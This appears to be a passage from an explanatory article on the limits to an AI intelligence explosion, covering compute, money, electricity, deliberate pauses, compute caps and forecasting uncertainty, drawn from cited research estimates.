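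Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would more likely begin in narrow abilities, such as making programs faster, than in all abilities at once. A narrow system might still discover a more general method of learning, which would spread the gains to other abilities.

### Chips, power and money

An intelligence explosion based only on software would still need chips, and much of the benefit of better software may depend on having more of them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular inventions. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. According to Tadepalli, the remaining gain, which doesn't depend on scale, is only about 2.6-fold.

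Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further has no effect until the developer gets more chips. A fixed supply of chips would then set a practical ceiling for software, even if much better AI were possible.

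Automated researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon if experiments were the only bottleneck. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a horizon that had doubled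 every seven months would double every 14 months.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Given that slowdown, the model predicts that in 2033 AI will reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. Without the slowdown, it would do so in 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The assumption that only compute limits research rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so the forecast can't be evidence against one. The authors did test part of the model on two families of LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off slightly for the largest LLMs. Adding human researchers to the model changed little. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the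 growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

Money limits how long compute can keep growing at its recent pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 700 billion dollars that Evans expects the four biggest technology firms to invest in 2026 would become about 27 trillion by 2030, not far below the yearly output of the American economy. By 2032 it would exceed the world's. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold yearly growth, at least until the shortage of chips slowed progress in algorithms too.

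AI could delay this limit by making the economy grow faster, which would pay for more chips and so for better AI. A survey of more than 5,000 executives found little sign of this so far. Nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than the economy, so individual companies may be able to use revenue from AI to fund better AI long before faster growth shows up in national statistics.

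Electricity leaves more room for growth, since AI chips use a small share of the supply, but companies need the power in particular places. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth 85 billion dollars over three years, about an eighth of what the four firms plan to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition on this scale would probably slow construction without stopping it.

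Genewein and colleagues add several other obstacles. High-quality data may run out. More advanced models may need so much compute that few copies can run, and developers may use most of their new chips for research or simulations. Tasks that still require people may slow the rest of the work. These obstacles could affect each of the paper's four routes to superintelligence differently: more scaling, new methods, large groups of AI systems, and self-improvement. A chip shortage, for instance, would directly hurt scaling but might matter less to a new method that needed fewer chips.

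### Deliberate pauses and limits

Companies or governments could also deliberately stop progress well below any technical limit. A temporary pause would mainly delay progress. If everyone stopped training new models for a year while factories kept making chips at the current rate of growth, developers would end the year with about 3.3 times as much computing capacity and could make up some of the lost time. A pause would set a practical ceiling only if it lasted indefinitely and covered every developer able to continue.

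A permanent limit on training compute would become less effective as software improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at the legal limit after four years would have 81 times the effective compute of one trained at the start. Eth and Davidson warn that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware in this way. The limit would stay effective for longer if most software gains depend on scale, as Gundlach's results suggest.

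Tadepalli proposes limiting efficiency instead. In the model, an explosion is impossible if the efficiency returns are at or below 1, however quickly AI learns new tasks. From the central estimate of 1.07, that would take a cut of about 6%. But estimates range from 0.45, where no limit would be necessary, to 2.52, where regulators would have to cut the returns by 60%. Regulators would also have to measure a quantity on which researchers disagree by a factor of about ten, and much of the work takes place inside companies.

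### What a forecaster can see a year ahead

The supply of chips is the closest equivalent to bandwidth. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Manufacturers need time to build factories and fill orders, data centres take time to build and connect to the grid, and technology companies announce much of their spending in advance. Barring a war or a financial crisis, a forecaster can therefore estimate next year's compute fairly well, as network planners could estimate capacity from the links they had on order. The number of staff at the leading laboratories is less certain, but it has been growing steadily, two- to threefold a year.

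The effect of all this on AI progress is much harder to predict. Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year when they cover the whole process of building a model. That nearly threefold gap is almost as large as a year's growth in total computing capacity. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing at three times its usual rate by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since a system might be able to build a successor without tripling the rate of progress.

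AI companies could feasibly publish records that narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how much compute they used to train each recent model, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated research, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They found no public data on how much compute goes to automated research.
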